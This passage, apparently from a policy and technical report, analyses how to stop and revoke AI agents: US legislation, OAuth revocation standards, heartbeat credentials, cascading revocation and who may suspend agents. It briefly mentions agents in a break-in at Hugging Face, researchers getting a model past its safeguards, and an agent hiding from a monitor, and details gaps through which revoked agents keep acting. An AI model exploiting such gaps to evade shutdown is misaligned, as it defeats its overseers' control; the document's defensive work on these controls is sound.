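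The bill also requires the company to have earned $500 million in the previous year from "such technology", which is ambiguous. If that means the particular model, the bill wouldn't cover any model in the calendar year of its release, or any model that a company uses only internally, so it wouldn't have covered either model in the Hugging Face attack. If it means all the company's covered models together, the bill could cover an unreleased model, because the definition of covered technology doesn't require the company to offer that model to anyone. DHS could settle the question when it updates the definitions, but Congress could do so more reliably by changing a few words.

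H.R. 9917 fits the Fable 5 case even less well. The model was three days old, and researchers had gotten it to do something its safeguards should have prevented. It hadn't resisted a shutdown or caused the deaths or damage that the bill requires, and it's hard to describe following a user's request as pursuing a goal of its own. DHS probably could not have used the bill to order the shutdown, which Lieu's office says Commerce had to achieve "awkwardly" with an export law.

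Under the bill, DHS could issue an order only if it found that an incident "has occurred". Hiding from a monitor counts as an incident even if nobody has been hurt, so DHS could sometimes act before any harm is done. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which supports the bill, said it would let the government act on a "credible risk" of catastrophe, but that phrase appears in the part about companies' technical capabilities.

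### Other proposals in Congress

Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, proposed an AI Emergency Button Act that would require a kill switch in any advanced model sold in the United States but let the companies decide whether to use it. On 16 September 2026 he asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, which one senator can block. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Senator Rand Paul, also a Republican, objected. Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that checks prescriptions, and proposed a committee to study the risks. Kennedy answered that another study would only cause delay.

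The FRONTIER Act, another House bill, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development over an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Unlike H.R. 9917, it would allow the government to act before an incident. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go further, banning superintelligent AI and pausing advanced development until a new federal department has guidelines in place, according to the Associated Press' *Bernie Sanders Unveils Bill to Ban Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

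The Stop Rogue AI Act is more modest but may be more relevant to credentials. It would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology develop ways to find agents, verify who built them and monitor what they do. An authority needs that information before it can order anyone to stop a particular agent.

### Arguments for a public power

The best reason to let public authorities order revocation is that an agent can harm people and companies that have no contract with anyone in charge of it, such as Hugging Face or a supplier that receives false orders from the purchasing agent. An authority could act for these outsiders, while the firm and its providers will think first of their own losses.

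Companies may also fail to act on what they know. OpenAI's staff let a test continue after the alarm in June. An outside authority with the same information might have decided differently, but DHS would have had it only if OpenAI had reported it.

Lieu's office adds that no current rule requires developers of powerful models to maintain a working way to intervene. It cites an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86% of voters supported such a requirement. Those voters supported making companies able to intervene, which Kennedy's bill would also do, but not necessarily letting the government decide when they must. Mark Beall of The AI Policy Network, another supporter, expects companies that can reliably intervene to release products faster and win more customers. If he is right, companies have a reason to build in this ability without a law.

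The Fable 5 order is a better argument for legislation. The government has shown that it will shut down a model under a law of doubtful relevance, so the practical choice may be between a power with written limits and an improvised one. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected to the order but supported a power to block unsafe deployments through a transparent and fair statutory process.

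### Arguments against it

In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, the bill's most detailed critic, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute think tank, thinks it "very unlikely" that the government could use such a power quickly enough to stop a cyberattack. The events of July support him, because OpenAI didn't connect its agents with the break-in at Hugging Face until about a week after the break-in ended. Even with the bill in force, DHS would not have known in time whom to order, and OpenAI would have had until early August to report.

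Thierer also warns that a government switch over any communications technology would be "extraordinarily dangerous" if abused, and sees a threat to free speech. According to Reason, a 2010 proposal for an internet kill switch failed partly over such fears. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein calls the Fable 5 order a "standardless export letter" and notes that Anthropic was already fighting a Pentagon blacklisting in court. This doesn't prove that the order was political, but the letter gave so few reasons that outsiders had little basis for judging it.

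A public order can also cause a mass outage. The Commerce Department's order targeted foreign nationals, but American customers also lost access to Fable 5. H.R. 9917 would at least require DHS to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when writing its rules.

Thierer also objects that companies would meet the government's minimum standard and then stop competing on safety. He compares this with drones, saying that years of paperwork held back American companies. The comparison is loose, because H.R. 9917 would let companies release models without prior approval.

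His argument that American law doesn't govern Chinese systems is stronger. An American order could at most keep a foreign company's service out of the US market, and an agent abroad could keep using it. The EU has the same limitation, although the AI Act applies to foreign companies that supply the EU. Open models are even harder to control, since most people who run their own copies would fall far below the bill's revenue threshold. Google could still void the mailbox token, wherever the agent or its model is.

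### Safeguards for public orders

| Safeguard | AI Act, Article 79 | H.R. 9917 | Fable 5 order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons | Authority must state exact grounds | DHS reports its findings to Congress | No specific details in the letter, according to Anthropic |
| Hearing beforehand | At least 10 working days to respond, unless the matter is urgent | None required | None; immediate effect |
| Review | National courts | DHS, then a federal appeals court | Lawsuit filed after 11 days |
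| Fixed end date | None | None | None; lifted after 18 days |

None of the three procedures has a fixed end date. An emergency order should lapse after a short period, perhaps a week, unless the authority renews it with fresh evidence. Otherwise officials have little reason to hurry, since the delay hurts the company and its customers rather than the officials. The authority should also specify what the company has to fix, so that both sides know when the order should end.

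Customers also need a way to object. If DHS suspended the firm's account by mistake, the firm might hear about it from the model provider, but only the provider could ask DHS to reconsider, and it might not do so for a customer with 40 employees. The firm should be able to show DHS that it suspended the wrong account and get an answer within a day.

An order should cover no more than is needed to stop the harm. If the purchasing agent were attacking suppliers' computers, an authority could order the runtime provider to stop that agent, suspend the credentials the provider had issued to it, and identify the companies that had issued its other credentials. The authority could then order those companies to suspend them. Legislators would have to create this power, and they should require a court to approve each order beforehand or, in an emergency, soon afterward.

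A public authority shouldn't be able to revoke credentials itself. A government system that could revoke them at thousands of companies would be an attractive target for hackers, and an official could use it without anyone outside the government knowing. If companies carry out the orders, someone at each company will at least see the order, and the company can challenge it in court.

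## Making a revocation reach every token and sub-agent

The firm, one of its providers or a public authority may decide to cut off the purchasing agent, but the agent keeps its access until every company that accepts its credentials has acted on the decision. Suppose the marketplace has replaced the agent's shared password with OAuth tokens, which the marketplace's login server issues and its order servers check. A forged email misleads the agent, and an employee presses the stop button at the runtime provider.

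### The request to the issuer

The runtime provider first asks the marketplace to void the agent's tokens. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013), also known as RFC 7009, defines a standard request for this. The runtime provider sends the token and its own credentials to the login server, which checks the credentials and confirms that it issued the token to that provider. A supplier who notices strange orders therefore can't use the request. The employee can still withdraw the permission directly at the marketplace.

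The login server then voids the token. The standard requires it to be able to void refresh tokens, but only recommends that it be able to void access tokens. If it can void both, voiding a refresh token should also void the access tokens issued under the same permission. If it can't void access tokens, the agent's current one works until it expires. Lodderstedt and colleagues had in mind users who log out or uninstall an app, and they say a revocation request isn't generally meant as a defence against stolen tokens.

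A success code from the server doesn't confirm that it has just revoked a token, because it sends the same code when the token it receives was already invalid. If a software fault makes the runtime provider send the wrong string, the reply still looks like a successful revocation. If the server replies that it is unavailable, the runtime provider must assume the token still works and try again later.

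RFC 7009 also handles only one token at a time and leaves it to each server whether to end related tokens. *OAuth 2.0 Agent Authorization Explicit Revocation* (Chen and Su, 2026) proposes a request that names an agent instead of a token. The sender would give a reason and choose how many levels of sub-agents to include, from none to all. The sender could also suspend the agent for a set number of seconds or remove only some of its permissions, such as permission to place orders. The reply would list every agent affected, the number of tokens revoked and any failures.

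This would suit the firm well, but the draft doesn't specify who may revoke whose agent, and its security section contains only "TBD". A rule about this matters more for a request that can stop any number of sub-agents than for one that voids a single token. The draft was due to expire on 29 October 2026 unless its authors renewed it.

### Access tokens that still work

Once the refresh token is void, the agent can't get new access tokens, but it may still have a current one.

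If the order servers look up the token at the login server for every order, the revocation takes effect at the next order, but every order then depends on the login server. When a lookup fails, the order server must either accept a token that may be void or refuse one that may be valid. Browser makers faced the same choice when checking whether website certificates had been revoked.

Order servers that check tokens themselves keep working during an outage, but they go on accepting the current token until it expires, so it should be short-lived. Under the draft standard *Agent Credential Attestation Protocol (ACAP)* (Yakung, 2026), a sub-agent's credential can't outlive the credential it came from.

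An early version of another draft, Singla's *Agent Identity Protocol (AIP)* (2026), bases the revocation check on the risk of the operation. For ordinary operations, a service checks a list of revoked agents that a registry must update within 15 minutes. For sensitive ones, it must query the registry every time. Singla treats choosing the looser check purely for speed as a misconfiguration. Under these rules, the marketplace could rely on the list when the agent browses its catalogue but query the registry before accepting an order.

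The companies can also tell one another about a revocation. The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework defines signed messages for security events, such as the end of a session. The sender can push a message, or the receiver can collect it. South describes this as a way to spread revocations in near real time. *Agent Authenticator* (2026), a preprint, proposes keeping an agent's keys in secure hardware and destroying them when the organisation's identity provider signals a revocation.

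Signals require the companies to connect their systems in advance and agree on what each message refers to. If Google reports that an employee's session has ended, the marketplace still has to map that session to the agent it concerns. Liu, Yu and Zhang had to write that mapping themselves when they tested Shared Signals for the conference paper *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (2026).

Global Token Revocation, a draft by Aaron Parecki, lets an outside party such as an identity provider ask an issuer to revoke all of a user's tokens and make the user log in again. This is useful when an attacker has taken over an employee's account. It is poorly suited to stopping a single agent, because the employee would lose access too.

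### What each minute of delay costs

The exposure window is the time between the start of harmful use and the moment the last usable credential stops working:

exposure window = detection + decision + delivery + remaining token life

Detection is the time until someone notices the problem, decision is the time from then until someone chooses to revoke, and delivery is the time the revocation takes to reach the platform. If the revocation never arrives, the agent can use its token until the token expires.

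For the last two terms, suppose the agent now places two €40 orders a minute, or €80 a minute. In the worst case, it receives a new token just before the firm revokes its authority. With 60-minute tokens and no signal, it can place orders worth 60 × €80 = €4,800. With 5-minute tokens the figure is €400, and a signal that arrives in 30 seconds reduces it to €40.

| Method | Longest delay after the decision | Orders at risk | What it takes per day |
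|---|---|---|---|
| 60-minute tokens | 60 minutes | €4,800 | 24 renewals |
| 5-minute tokens | 5 minutes | €400 | 288 renewals |
| Signal within 30 seconds | 30 seconds | €40 | A working connection between the companies |
| Lookup at every order | Until the next order | Close to zero | 2,880 lookups |
| Permission for ten orders at a time | Ten orders | €400 | 288 renewals |

Renewing a token every five minutes takes 288 renewals a day, which is trivial for one agent. A runtime provider with 100,000 agents would have to handle 28.8 million a day, and an issuer outage of more than five minutes would stop all the agents.

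Signals and short lifetimes work best together. If one signal in a hundred fails to arrive, the average loss with 60-minute tokens is 0.99 × €40 + 0.01 × €4,800, or about €88. With 5-minute tokens it is about €44. The shorter lifetime makes a bigger difference in the worst case, when a lost signal costs €400 instead of €4,800.

*The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026), a preprint by an engineer at the identity company Okta, recommends limiting the number of operations instead of the time. Under a time limit, the possible harm is proportional to the agent's speed multiplied by the token's lifetime. If the purchasing agent became ten times faster, 5-minute tokens would put €4,000 at risk, while a permission for ten orders would still put only €400 at risk. South's paper for the OpenID Foundation also favours limiting operations for fast agents.

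In Parakhin's simulation, an agent performing 100 operations per time step carried out 6,000 unauthorised operations when its token lasted 60 steps. Pushing the revocation to the agent with a delay of five steps reduced that to 500, and a limit of 50 operations reduced it to 50. These results follow from the assumptions, so the simulation mainly confirms the arithmetic. The limit applies to each permission separately, so ten sub-agents with 50 operations each could perform 500. It also counts operations regardless of their size, so the firm would need a spending limit as well, because an order for €40,000 counts as one operation.

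The time taken to detect a problem and decide to revoke can matter far more than anything in the table. If the agent goes wrong at six on Friday evening and nobody notices until nine on Monday morning, it could order parts worth €302,400 in those 63 hours, unless it reaches its payment limit first. Shortening the token's lifetime by 55 minutes would make little difference. The firm may also have to honour orders that suppliers accepted during the delay, under the legal doctrine of apparent authority.

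### Credentials that need a heartbeat

A stop signal has to reach every platform. The preprint *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026) describes the reverse approach, in which sub-agents lose access when a signal stops arriving.

The parent agent sends its sub-agents a signed message, the heartbeat, every ten seconds. It contains the number of the current ten-second interval. A sub-agent attaches the latest heartbeat to each request and signs the whole with its own key. The platform checks both signatures, using a stored copy of the parent's public key, and compares the interval number with its own clock. It refuses the request if the heartbeat is more than 30 seconds old. When someone stops the parent, its sub-agents run out of fresh heartbeats, even if they can't be reached or ignore instructions to stop. The longest time a sub-agent can continue is

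W ≤ W_max + Δh + ε

where W_max is the maximum age of a heartbeat, Δh is the interval between heartbeats and ε is the difference between the parent's and the platform's clocks. With the values above, W is 40 seconds plus the clock difference. The purchasing agent's ordering sub-agent could spend about €53 in 40 seconds.

Deochake, who works at the security company SentinelOne, tested the design with five agents running on GPT-4o-mini. After he stopped their parent, agents with ordinary one-hour tokens made 175 more tool calls in about 45 seconds and could have continued for most of the hour. Agents that needed heartbeats made 48 calls in 12 seconds and then none. In a hierarchy of 49 agents on four levels, all 48 descendants lost access within 16 seconds of the parent's shutdown, under the 20-second limit. In one smaller test, a sub-agent's sub-agent lost access after 8.16 seconds, slightly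 over the calculated limit of 8. The excess is small enough to be a timing error, but it's a reason not to treat the limit as exact.

The 90-fold improvement claimed in the preprint comes from comparing 40 seconds with a one-hour token lifetime. Compared with a 5-minute lifetime, the improvement is 7.5-fold.

Heartbeats use little bandwidth, about 16 kilobytes a second for 1,000 sub-agents. The main drawback is that a network fault can stop agents that are working properly, because every sub-agent loses access if heartbeats don't get through for 40 seconds. In a simulation with 10% of heartbeats lost at random, platforms wrongly refused 0.15% of requests, and sending heartbeats by two routes reduced this to 0.01%. Real faults often last longer than these random losses and affect many agents at once. If a platform's clock is 30 seconds slow, a sub-agent can keep its access for up to 70 seconds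 instead of 40.

A heartbeat shows only that the parent is running. If a forged email misleads the purchasing agent, the agent will keep sending heartbeats until someone stops it, so the runtime provider should control the heartbeats. A thief who copies the signing key can produce valid heartbeats indefinitely, and someone has to tell every platform to reject the key. Deochake would keep the key in secure hardware for this reason.

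Liu, Yu and Zhang compared simplified models of ten methods, including heartbeats, on the same simulated traffic to 1,000 gateways, the servers that decide whether an agent's call may reach a tool. In the simulation, an operator withheld revocations from a fifth of the gateways. Two methods met all the study's requirements: pushing signals, with a separate route for repairing missed ones, and regularly collecting a signed log. Pushing with repair let through 0.9 calls per gateway after revocation, while the log let through 51.

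Heartbeats failed because they used 12 messages per gateway, above the limit of 8.1, and left no record of the revocation. When the operator withheld revocations from half the gateways, pushing with repair also exceeded the message limit. The researchers chose these limits themselves, so a firm that cares more about stopping an agent quickly than about sending 12 small messages per gateway might prefer heartbeats.

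### When the person who delegated leaves

Cascade revocation ends an agent's authority and all authority derived from it. If a forged email has misled the purchasing agent, the firm will want that agent's sub-agents to stop as well. It's less clear what should happen when the employee who set up the agent leaves the firm.

In a 2020 exchange on a mailing list about digital credentials, David Chadwick wrote that if he were a boss and revoked an employee's permission, he would want "all instances of this to be revoked." Alan Karp disagreed and answered that this requires a different mechanism. In his design, a piece of software called the "Bob-agent" holds the permissions for an employee named Bob, and Bob gets permission to use the software. When Bob is fired, his employer revokes only his permission to use the Bob-agent.

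Karp's reason was that the boss might be the one who leaves. A full cascade would then end every permission the boss had passed on, and nobody could get any work done. In the firm's case, purchasing would stop the day the employee who clicked through the consent screen resigned.

Karp's answer has a weakness too. Any access Bob passed on through the Bob-agent remains valid after he leaves, including access he gave to an accomplice or to an AI agent that only he was using, so somebody has to review it. Chadwick also objected to the complexity, asking whether every user would now have two "selves".

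Which answer applies should depend on why the employee left. If the firm suspects fraud, it should suspend all the access the employee passed on and restore it piece by piece. After an ordinary resignation, it should end the employee's own access, transfer the agents to a colleague and give that colleague a deadline, perhaps a week, to confirm or end each one. The handover is easier if the firm records its purchasing department as the source of the agents' authority from the start. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026), a preprint, includes a comparable step, an "independent re-root".

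### Sub-agents that work for two parents

A cascade can also stop too much when agents share a sub-agent. Suppose a budgeting agent also uses the quote sub-agent. If the firm withdraws the purchasing agent's right to use that sub-agent, a simple cascade shuts it down and the budgeting agent gets no more quotes.

Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, a preprint that shares two authors with the gateway study, define which agents should lose authority. They draw each delegation as an arrow from one agent to another. If G is the whole network and e is the arrow that someone withdraws, the agents that should stop are

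T(e, G) = reach(G) \ reach(G \ {e})

These are the agents that had a path of delegations from a trusted starting point before the withdrawal and have none afterwards. The quote sub-agent still has a path through the budgeting agent, so it keeps running.

A cascade can also revoke less than the rule requires. If the runtime provider follows only its own records, it will miss the delivery sub-agent at the freight company, whose only authority came through the purchasing agent.

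Systems also have to process simultaneous withdrawals together. If the firm withdraws the authority that the quote sub-agent gets from both its parents, software that checks each withdrawal separately will find the path through the other parent still intact and won't stop the sub-agent.

The researchers ran 25 combinations of workflow and input 20 times each. In 13 of the combinations, at least two agents shared a sub-agent. Their method kept all 320 shared sub-agents that a simple cascade would have stopped. Because they chose the workflows, the results don't show how common sharing is in business use. They also don't cover how a revocation reaches each agent. Their rule keeps an agent running as long as one path survives, so it doesn't fit an agent that needs two people's approval.

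Sparing a shared sub-agent is wrong if the sub-agent is compromised. The quote sub-agent may have read the forged email, in which case the firm should suspend it for both parents. Even if it isn't compromised, it may still have unfinished jobs from the purchasing agent. Zhu and Wang warn that it could complete those jobs with the authority it still has from its other parent. They would let each job continue only if its remaining authority is sufficient, and would require the system to record the switch to that authority.

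### No common issuer

A cascading revocation requires a record of which credentials came from which. *Law at the Speed of AI* describes revocation as invalidating every credential derived from the revoked one, including those of sub-agents, whether or not the agent cooperates. This works if all the platforms check credentials against a shared system. But the purchasing agent's credentials come from five issuers, and the marketplace has no record of the tokens that Google or the runtime provider created.

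Some token designs let an agent make a narrower copy of its own token for a sub-agent without contacting the issuer. The agent can then delegate exactly what a task needs, even when the issuer is offline. But the issuer has no record of these copies and can't list them, and a sub-agent may have passed on copies of its own. South calls revocation in such chains "largely unsolved".

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for Australia's industry department, explains why revocation gets harder as agents cross company boundaries, and distinguishes three settings. In the first, one organisation governs every agent and can stop any of them. In the second, several organisations share an environment and its rules, so they can require each other to act. In the third, agents meet on the open internet with no central authority. The firm is between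 the second and third settings, because it has contracts with the marketplace and the runtime provider but perhaps none with the freight company.

Singla's draft would fill the gap with a registry of agents and revocations. The registry could revoke an agent's whole authority, some of its permissions or its ability to delegate. When it revokes an agent, that agent's sub-agents would lose access by the time their tokens expire. Although the design is meant to work without centralised identity providers, every sensitive operation would depend on the registry being online. The registry would also work only with platforms that join it. A company, a service or a group of companies could run one, so the firm's suppliers might use different registries.

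Until its suppliers share a system, the firm can set two simpler rules: sub-agents may not delegate further without telling the runtime provider, and every sub-agent's credential must expire no later than its parent's. The delivery sub-agent's 30-day token would break the second rule, since the purchasing agent's tokens last an hour.

### Work already in the queue

By now the marketplace has voided the tokens and the runtime provider has stopped the sub-agents it can reach, but orders may still go through. Before the employee pressed the button, the agent had reserved 400 brackets at the marketplace and scheduled a job to confirm the purchase at midnight. The marketplace checked the agent's token when it accepted the job and may not check it again before running it.

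Scheduled actions survived a cancelled task in the tests that Zhu and Wang ran. Their preprint proposes a way to shut down everything that depends on one source of authority:

1. The system permanently records that the authority has ended and stops issuing anything new under it.
2. Each company sets up a "fence" at the point where an action takes effect. For the brackets, this is where the marketplace turns a reservation into an order. From then on, the fence blocks actions that depend on the old authority.
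3. Each company lists the jobs, timers, reservations and messages that the old authority created, and ends or accounts for each one.
4. The companies compare the messages they have sent one another. One company's queue may be empty just before it sends a message, and another's just before it receives it, so two accurate reports of an empty queue can miss a job in transit.
5. A separate checker combines the reports and answers that the authority is finished, that it is still active, or that nobody can tell.

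The third possible answer, that nobody can tell, keeps a missing reply from counting as success. If the freight company doesn't respond, that remains the answer however long the firm waits. The firm can never get a positive answer that covers a company unable to block late actions or report on them.

The researchers' software gave the expected result in all 17 test scenarios, and a separate checker rejected all 44 records they had deliberately falsified. The tests used no real outside providers, so the results support the procedure's logic but don't show that companies would adopt it. The procedure also can't undo an order that the marketplace confirmed before the fence was in place.

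### Why an acknowledgement isn't proof

The employee now wants to know whether the agent has stopped. Liu, Yu and Zhang divide a revocation into six stages, which they number C0 to C5:

| Stage | What has happened | At the marketplace |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | The issuer has recorded the revocation | The login server marks the token void |
| C1 | A signal is waiting to go out | The login server queues a message |
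| C2 | The receiver has acknowledged it | The system that updates the order servers replies "accepted" |
| C3 | The receiver has stored it | That system saves the message |
| C4 | Every gateway enforces it | All the order servers refuse the token |
| C5 | No further effects have occurred | No new orders appear during a set period |

A company can truthfully report any of the first four stages while an order server is still accepting the agent. The researchers prove that no record ending at C3 can establish whether a revocation is complete. They imagine two cases with identical records up to that point. In one, every gateway receives the revocation. In the other, the connection to one gateway fails and the agent makes another change through it. Anyone who sees only the records has to give the same answer in both cases, so they can't confirm the first revocation is complete without also wrongly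 confirming the second.

They then produced this failure on 16 cloud machines. Two receivers each passed revocations to four gateways. The researchers blocked one receiver's connection to its gateways, but both receivers still acknowledged and stored a revocation. Of 225 calls that should have failed, 112 succeeded, and each created a real file or database entry. The result was the same in all 30 repetitions and in 30 more on a separate set of machines. When the researchers restored the connection, the gateways refused every call. About half the calls succeeded because half the gateways were cut off, so the figure doesn't indicate how often this failure happens in practice.

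A second test used an existing AI agent that chose its own next steps. When the revocation reached the gateways, the agent made 31 more calls, and all of them failed. When the revocation reached the receiver but not the gateways, the agent made 344 more calls and changed files or databases 145 times. The test covered only ten tasks with one model, and the agent completed its task in 4 of 60 runs. It still shows that an agent can keep changing data after a receiver has confirmed the revocation.

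A backup route may not help. The researchers found that a receiver could collect revocations instead of waiting for them, but could not collect any it had already acknowledged. The sender should therefore keep a revocation open until the gateways, and not just the receiver, have confirmed it.

Chen and Su's proposed reply has the same problem. It can report a revocation as "completed" and count the messages sent, but sending a message reaches only C1. The optional completion notice in Global Token Revocation covers the issuer's own work, not what happens at the gateways.

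The marketplace should tell the runtime provider when each order server began refusing the token. The runtime provider should then watch for new orders, for example until the last of the agent's tokens would have expired. The researchers suggest pausing new calls until the gateways confirm the revocation, or checking each important call online in the meantime. If an order appears, the record should keep showing it even if the missing confirmation arrives later.

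Even then, the result covers only the order servers on the marketplace's list and the period when someone was watching. If the marketplace left a server off the list, or the delivery sub-agent has a token that nobody recorded, part of the agent can keep working even though every confirmation is correct.

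## Dividing the rights and settling disputes between holders

Even when every server refuses the purchasing agent's tokens, the companies involved may disagree about whether the agent should have been stopped, who may restore its access, and who pays if stopping it was a mistake. The answers depend on how the companies divide the power to revoke its credentials.

### Four ways to divide the power

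The simplest arrangement gives the power to the principal alone. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), a proposal for identifying agents without a central authority, comes close to this. An agent's human owner issues the credential that delegates authority, for a set period and with set permissions, and the credential can be revoked before the period ends. Giving a firm sole power to revoke its agent's credential would prevent competitors from stopping the agent, but nobody could stop it while the firm's staff were asleep. A firm that was using its agent to cheat suppliers would also not want to revoke the credential.

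Issuers could hold the power instead, as certificate authorities do for websites. But the purchasing agent has five issuers, so the firm would have to persuade each one to revoke, and an issuer may hesitate to act against a paying customer.

With a central registry, one decision could apply to everybody. *Law at the Speed of AI* describes a system in which a preset trigger can start a revocation. The system records the revocation on a registry and sends it to each counterparty's software, which then refuses the agent. This is fast, but a mistaken entry would shut the agent out everywhere, and anyone who could hack the registry or pressure its operator could do the same.

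The last option is to let each party cut off what it controls. *Delegation Rights* (2026), a paper on users' right to act through AI agents, proposes a version of this. The user can end the agent's authority without closing the account, and the platform can refuse automation that is unsafe or breaks the rules, provided it has evidence.

| Situation | Principal only | Issuers only | Central registry | Each party in its own domain |
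|---|---|---|---|---|
| The firm's staff are asleep | Agent continues | Each issuer can act | Registry can act | Any party can act |
| The firm is misusing the agent | Agent continues | Each issuer can act | Registry can act | Any party can act |
| Someone wants to shut out a competitor | Hard to do | Affects one issuer's credentials | Affects every service that has joined | Affects one service |
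| The whole agent has to stop at once | Only if every company obeys the firm | Only if all issuers act | Yes, at services that have joined | Only if the parties tell one another |

Separate domains limit the damage from any one party's mistake or bad motive, and they match the control the companies already have. However, several parties can now disagree.

### What published proposals assign

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes systems outside an agent that would identify it, shape its dealings with others and help repair the harm it does. One system would certify claims about an agent, such as which tools it can use or how much autonomy it has. A user, the company that deploys the agent or an outside auditor could make the claims, and the system would include a way to revoke them.

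The researchers leave open who should make each claim, when someone should revoke a certificate, and what recourse should follow a mistake. Their certificates also describe an agent rather than give it access, so revoking one would stop the purchasing agent only at services that require it.

The 2026 Singapore Consensus's companion report on agents assigns tasks by role. Agent developers build the systems that issue credentials and the controls that stop agents. Deployers manage the credentials over their lifetime and decide how serious a problem must be before someone intervenes. Cloud platforms tie credentials to the environment where the agent runs. Whoever controls that environment must reverse the agent's effects when necessary.

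The firm would set the thresholds, and the runtime provider would build most of the controls. But the principles on identity and interruption contain no rule for when the provider wants to stop the agent and the firm doesn't. The companion report leaves the safe retirement of agents, including revoking their credentials, to future work.

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's digital regulator, IMDA, focuses on what happens inside one organisation. It recommends that a central system issue and track every agent's identity, so that the organisation can spot anomalies and remove identities it no longer needs. Each identity should be traceable to a supervising agent, a person or a department.

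IMDA recommends that contracts with outside companies make each side's obligations clear. It suggests terms on security, performance and data protection, but doesn't mention who may suspend or restart an agent. The firm should add those terms, because its contract with the runtime provider may be the only place where the two companies can agree on them in advance.

### Why the choice of holder matters

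Call any party that can cut off part of the agent's access a holder. Two holders with the same evidence can reasonably make different decisions, because they bear different costs. The test that the firm's employee used for a suspension works for any holder. If p is the probability that the agent is harmful, D the cost of stopping a harmless agent and H the harm that stopping a harmful one avoids, stopping is worthwhile when

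p > D / (D + H)

In the constructed figures below, "society" means everyone affected, including the holders.

| Whose costs | D | H | Stops the agent when p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society | €2,000 | €50,000 | 3.8% |
| Platform | €100 | €20,000 | 0.5% |
| Model provider | €50 | €500 | 9.1% |

The platform loses little by turning away one customer's agent but bears much of the damage from fraud. It would therefore stop an agent with a 2% chance of being harmful, even though stopping it costs society €1,960 on average and prevents only €1,000 of harm. The model provider bears hardly any of the damage, so it would let an agent with a 6% chance of being harmful continue. This saves society €1,880 on average but allows €3,000 of harm.

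A holder would use society's threshold for revoking credentials if it bore the same share of the harm as of the cost of a needless stop. The platform bears 40% of the harm but only 5% of the cost of a needless stop, so it revokes too readily. If it had to pay the firm €700 for each needless stop, it would bear 40% of both, and its threshold would rise to society's 3.8%. If it had to bear the whole €2,000, its threshold would rise to 9.1%, and it would be as slow to revoke as the model provider. The model provider is too slow because it bears a smaller share of the harm than of the cost of a needless stop. Making it liable for another €750 of harm would lower its threshold to 3.8%.

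The model leaves out a lot. Holders rarely have the same evidence, so they will disagree about p as well as costs. One holder's stop usually prevents only part of the harm, and each may wait for another to act. An hour's suspension costs much less than a revocation. Some losses, such as a delayed operation, are hard to express in euros. If a platform profits from keeping a competitor's agent out, D is negative for the platform, which would then stop the agent even if certain it was harmless.

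The calculation also shows a weakness in letting every holder act alone. If they all have the same evidence, the holder with the lowest threshold decides when the agent first loses access. In this example, that holder is the platform, at 0.5%.

### An allocation for the purchasing agent

A simple rule could be that any holder may stop the agent within its own domain, but none may restore authority that another has withdrawn. The agent can resume a task only when every holder whose stop affects that task has lifted that stop. The proposed matrix below applies this rule to the purchasing agent.

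| Party | May request a stop from | May suspend | May revoke | Must hear about | May reinstate | Hears appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm | Every holder, without giving a reason | The whole agent | Any authority it delegated | Every stop, with reasons | What it stopped | No |
| Runtime provider | Issuers, model provider | Agents on its machines | Credentials it issued | Every stop | What it stopped | First complaint about its own stops |
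| Model provider | Runtime provider | Its service to this agent | Its own key | Stops for safety reasons | What it stopped | First complaint about its own stops |
| Google, marketplace, payment provider | Runtime provider, firm | Credentials they issued; they can refuse others | Credentials they issued | Stops that affect their service | What they stopped | First complaint about their own stops |
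| Competent authority | Companies, by legal order | Only through companies | Only through companies | Serious incidents | It can lift its own order | No; courts do |
| Supplier or other outsider | Any holder, with evidence | Nothing | Nothing | The result of its report | Nothing | No |
| Independent reviewer | Nobody | Nothing | Nothing | Complaints that a company has rejected | It can order a company to lift an unjustified stop | Yes |

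The reviewer is a limited exception to the rule. It can't override a public authority, and neither it nor anyone else can make the firm take its agent back.

### The owner changes her mind

The firm's owner decides she would rather have an employee phone the suppliers, though the agent has done nothing wrong. When she presses the stop button, the runtime provider has to act on it. The provider may ask for her reasons, but it can't require her to answer or view a discount offer before it stops the agent.

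The quote sub-agent keeps running because it still has authority from the budgeting agent. Liu and colleagues want platforms to be able to check this from signed evidence the platforms already hold, so that a supplier's website doesn't turn the sub-agent away by mistake.

*Delegation Rights* says revocation should also stop any pending automated action and trigger any duty the agent's operator has to delete data.

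Two days later, the owner regrets her decision. Nobody else has stopped the agent, so she can delegate again. If the marketplace had found false orders in the meantime and refused the agent, her new delegation wouldn't lift that refusal.

### A thief steals a token at night

At two in the morning, a thief copies the payment token from the runtime provider's storage and tries to buy laptops with it. Ten minutes later, the payment provider notices an unfamiliar machine using the token and suspends it without waking anyone at the firm.

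A low threshold for suspension makes sense at this hour. If the firm never orders parts at night, a needless suspension until morning might cost it €20. With €5,000 at risk, suspending is worthwhile if the chance of losing that money exceeds 0.4%. IMDA similarly recommends denying an agent's action by default when its human supervisors are unreachable.

The payment provider alerts the firm and the runtime provider. Because the thief may have copied other secrets from the same storage, the runtime provider suspends the agent and warns Google and the marketplace, which can each decide what to do about their own tokens.

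At half past seven, an employee reads the messages and wants the agent back by nine. She can't overrule either suspension. The payment provider revokes the stolen token permanently, since the thief still has a copy, and issues a new one after she logs in and confirms the request. The runtime provider lifts its suspension only after it closes the leak. Until then, the staff have to order by hand.

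### An authority withdraws the model during a hospital's order

A hospital is waiting for the firm to deliver replacement ventilator valves. The purchasing agent has bought half the components when an authority orders the model provider to withdraw the model immediately.

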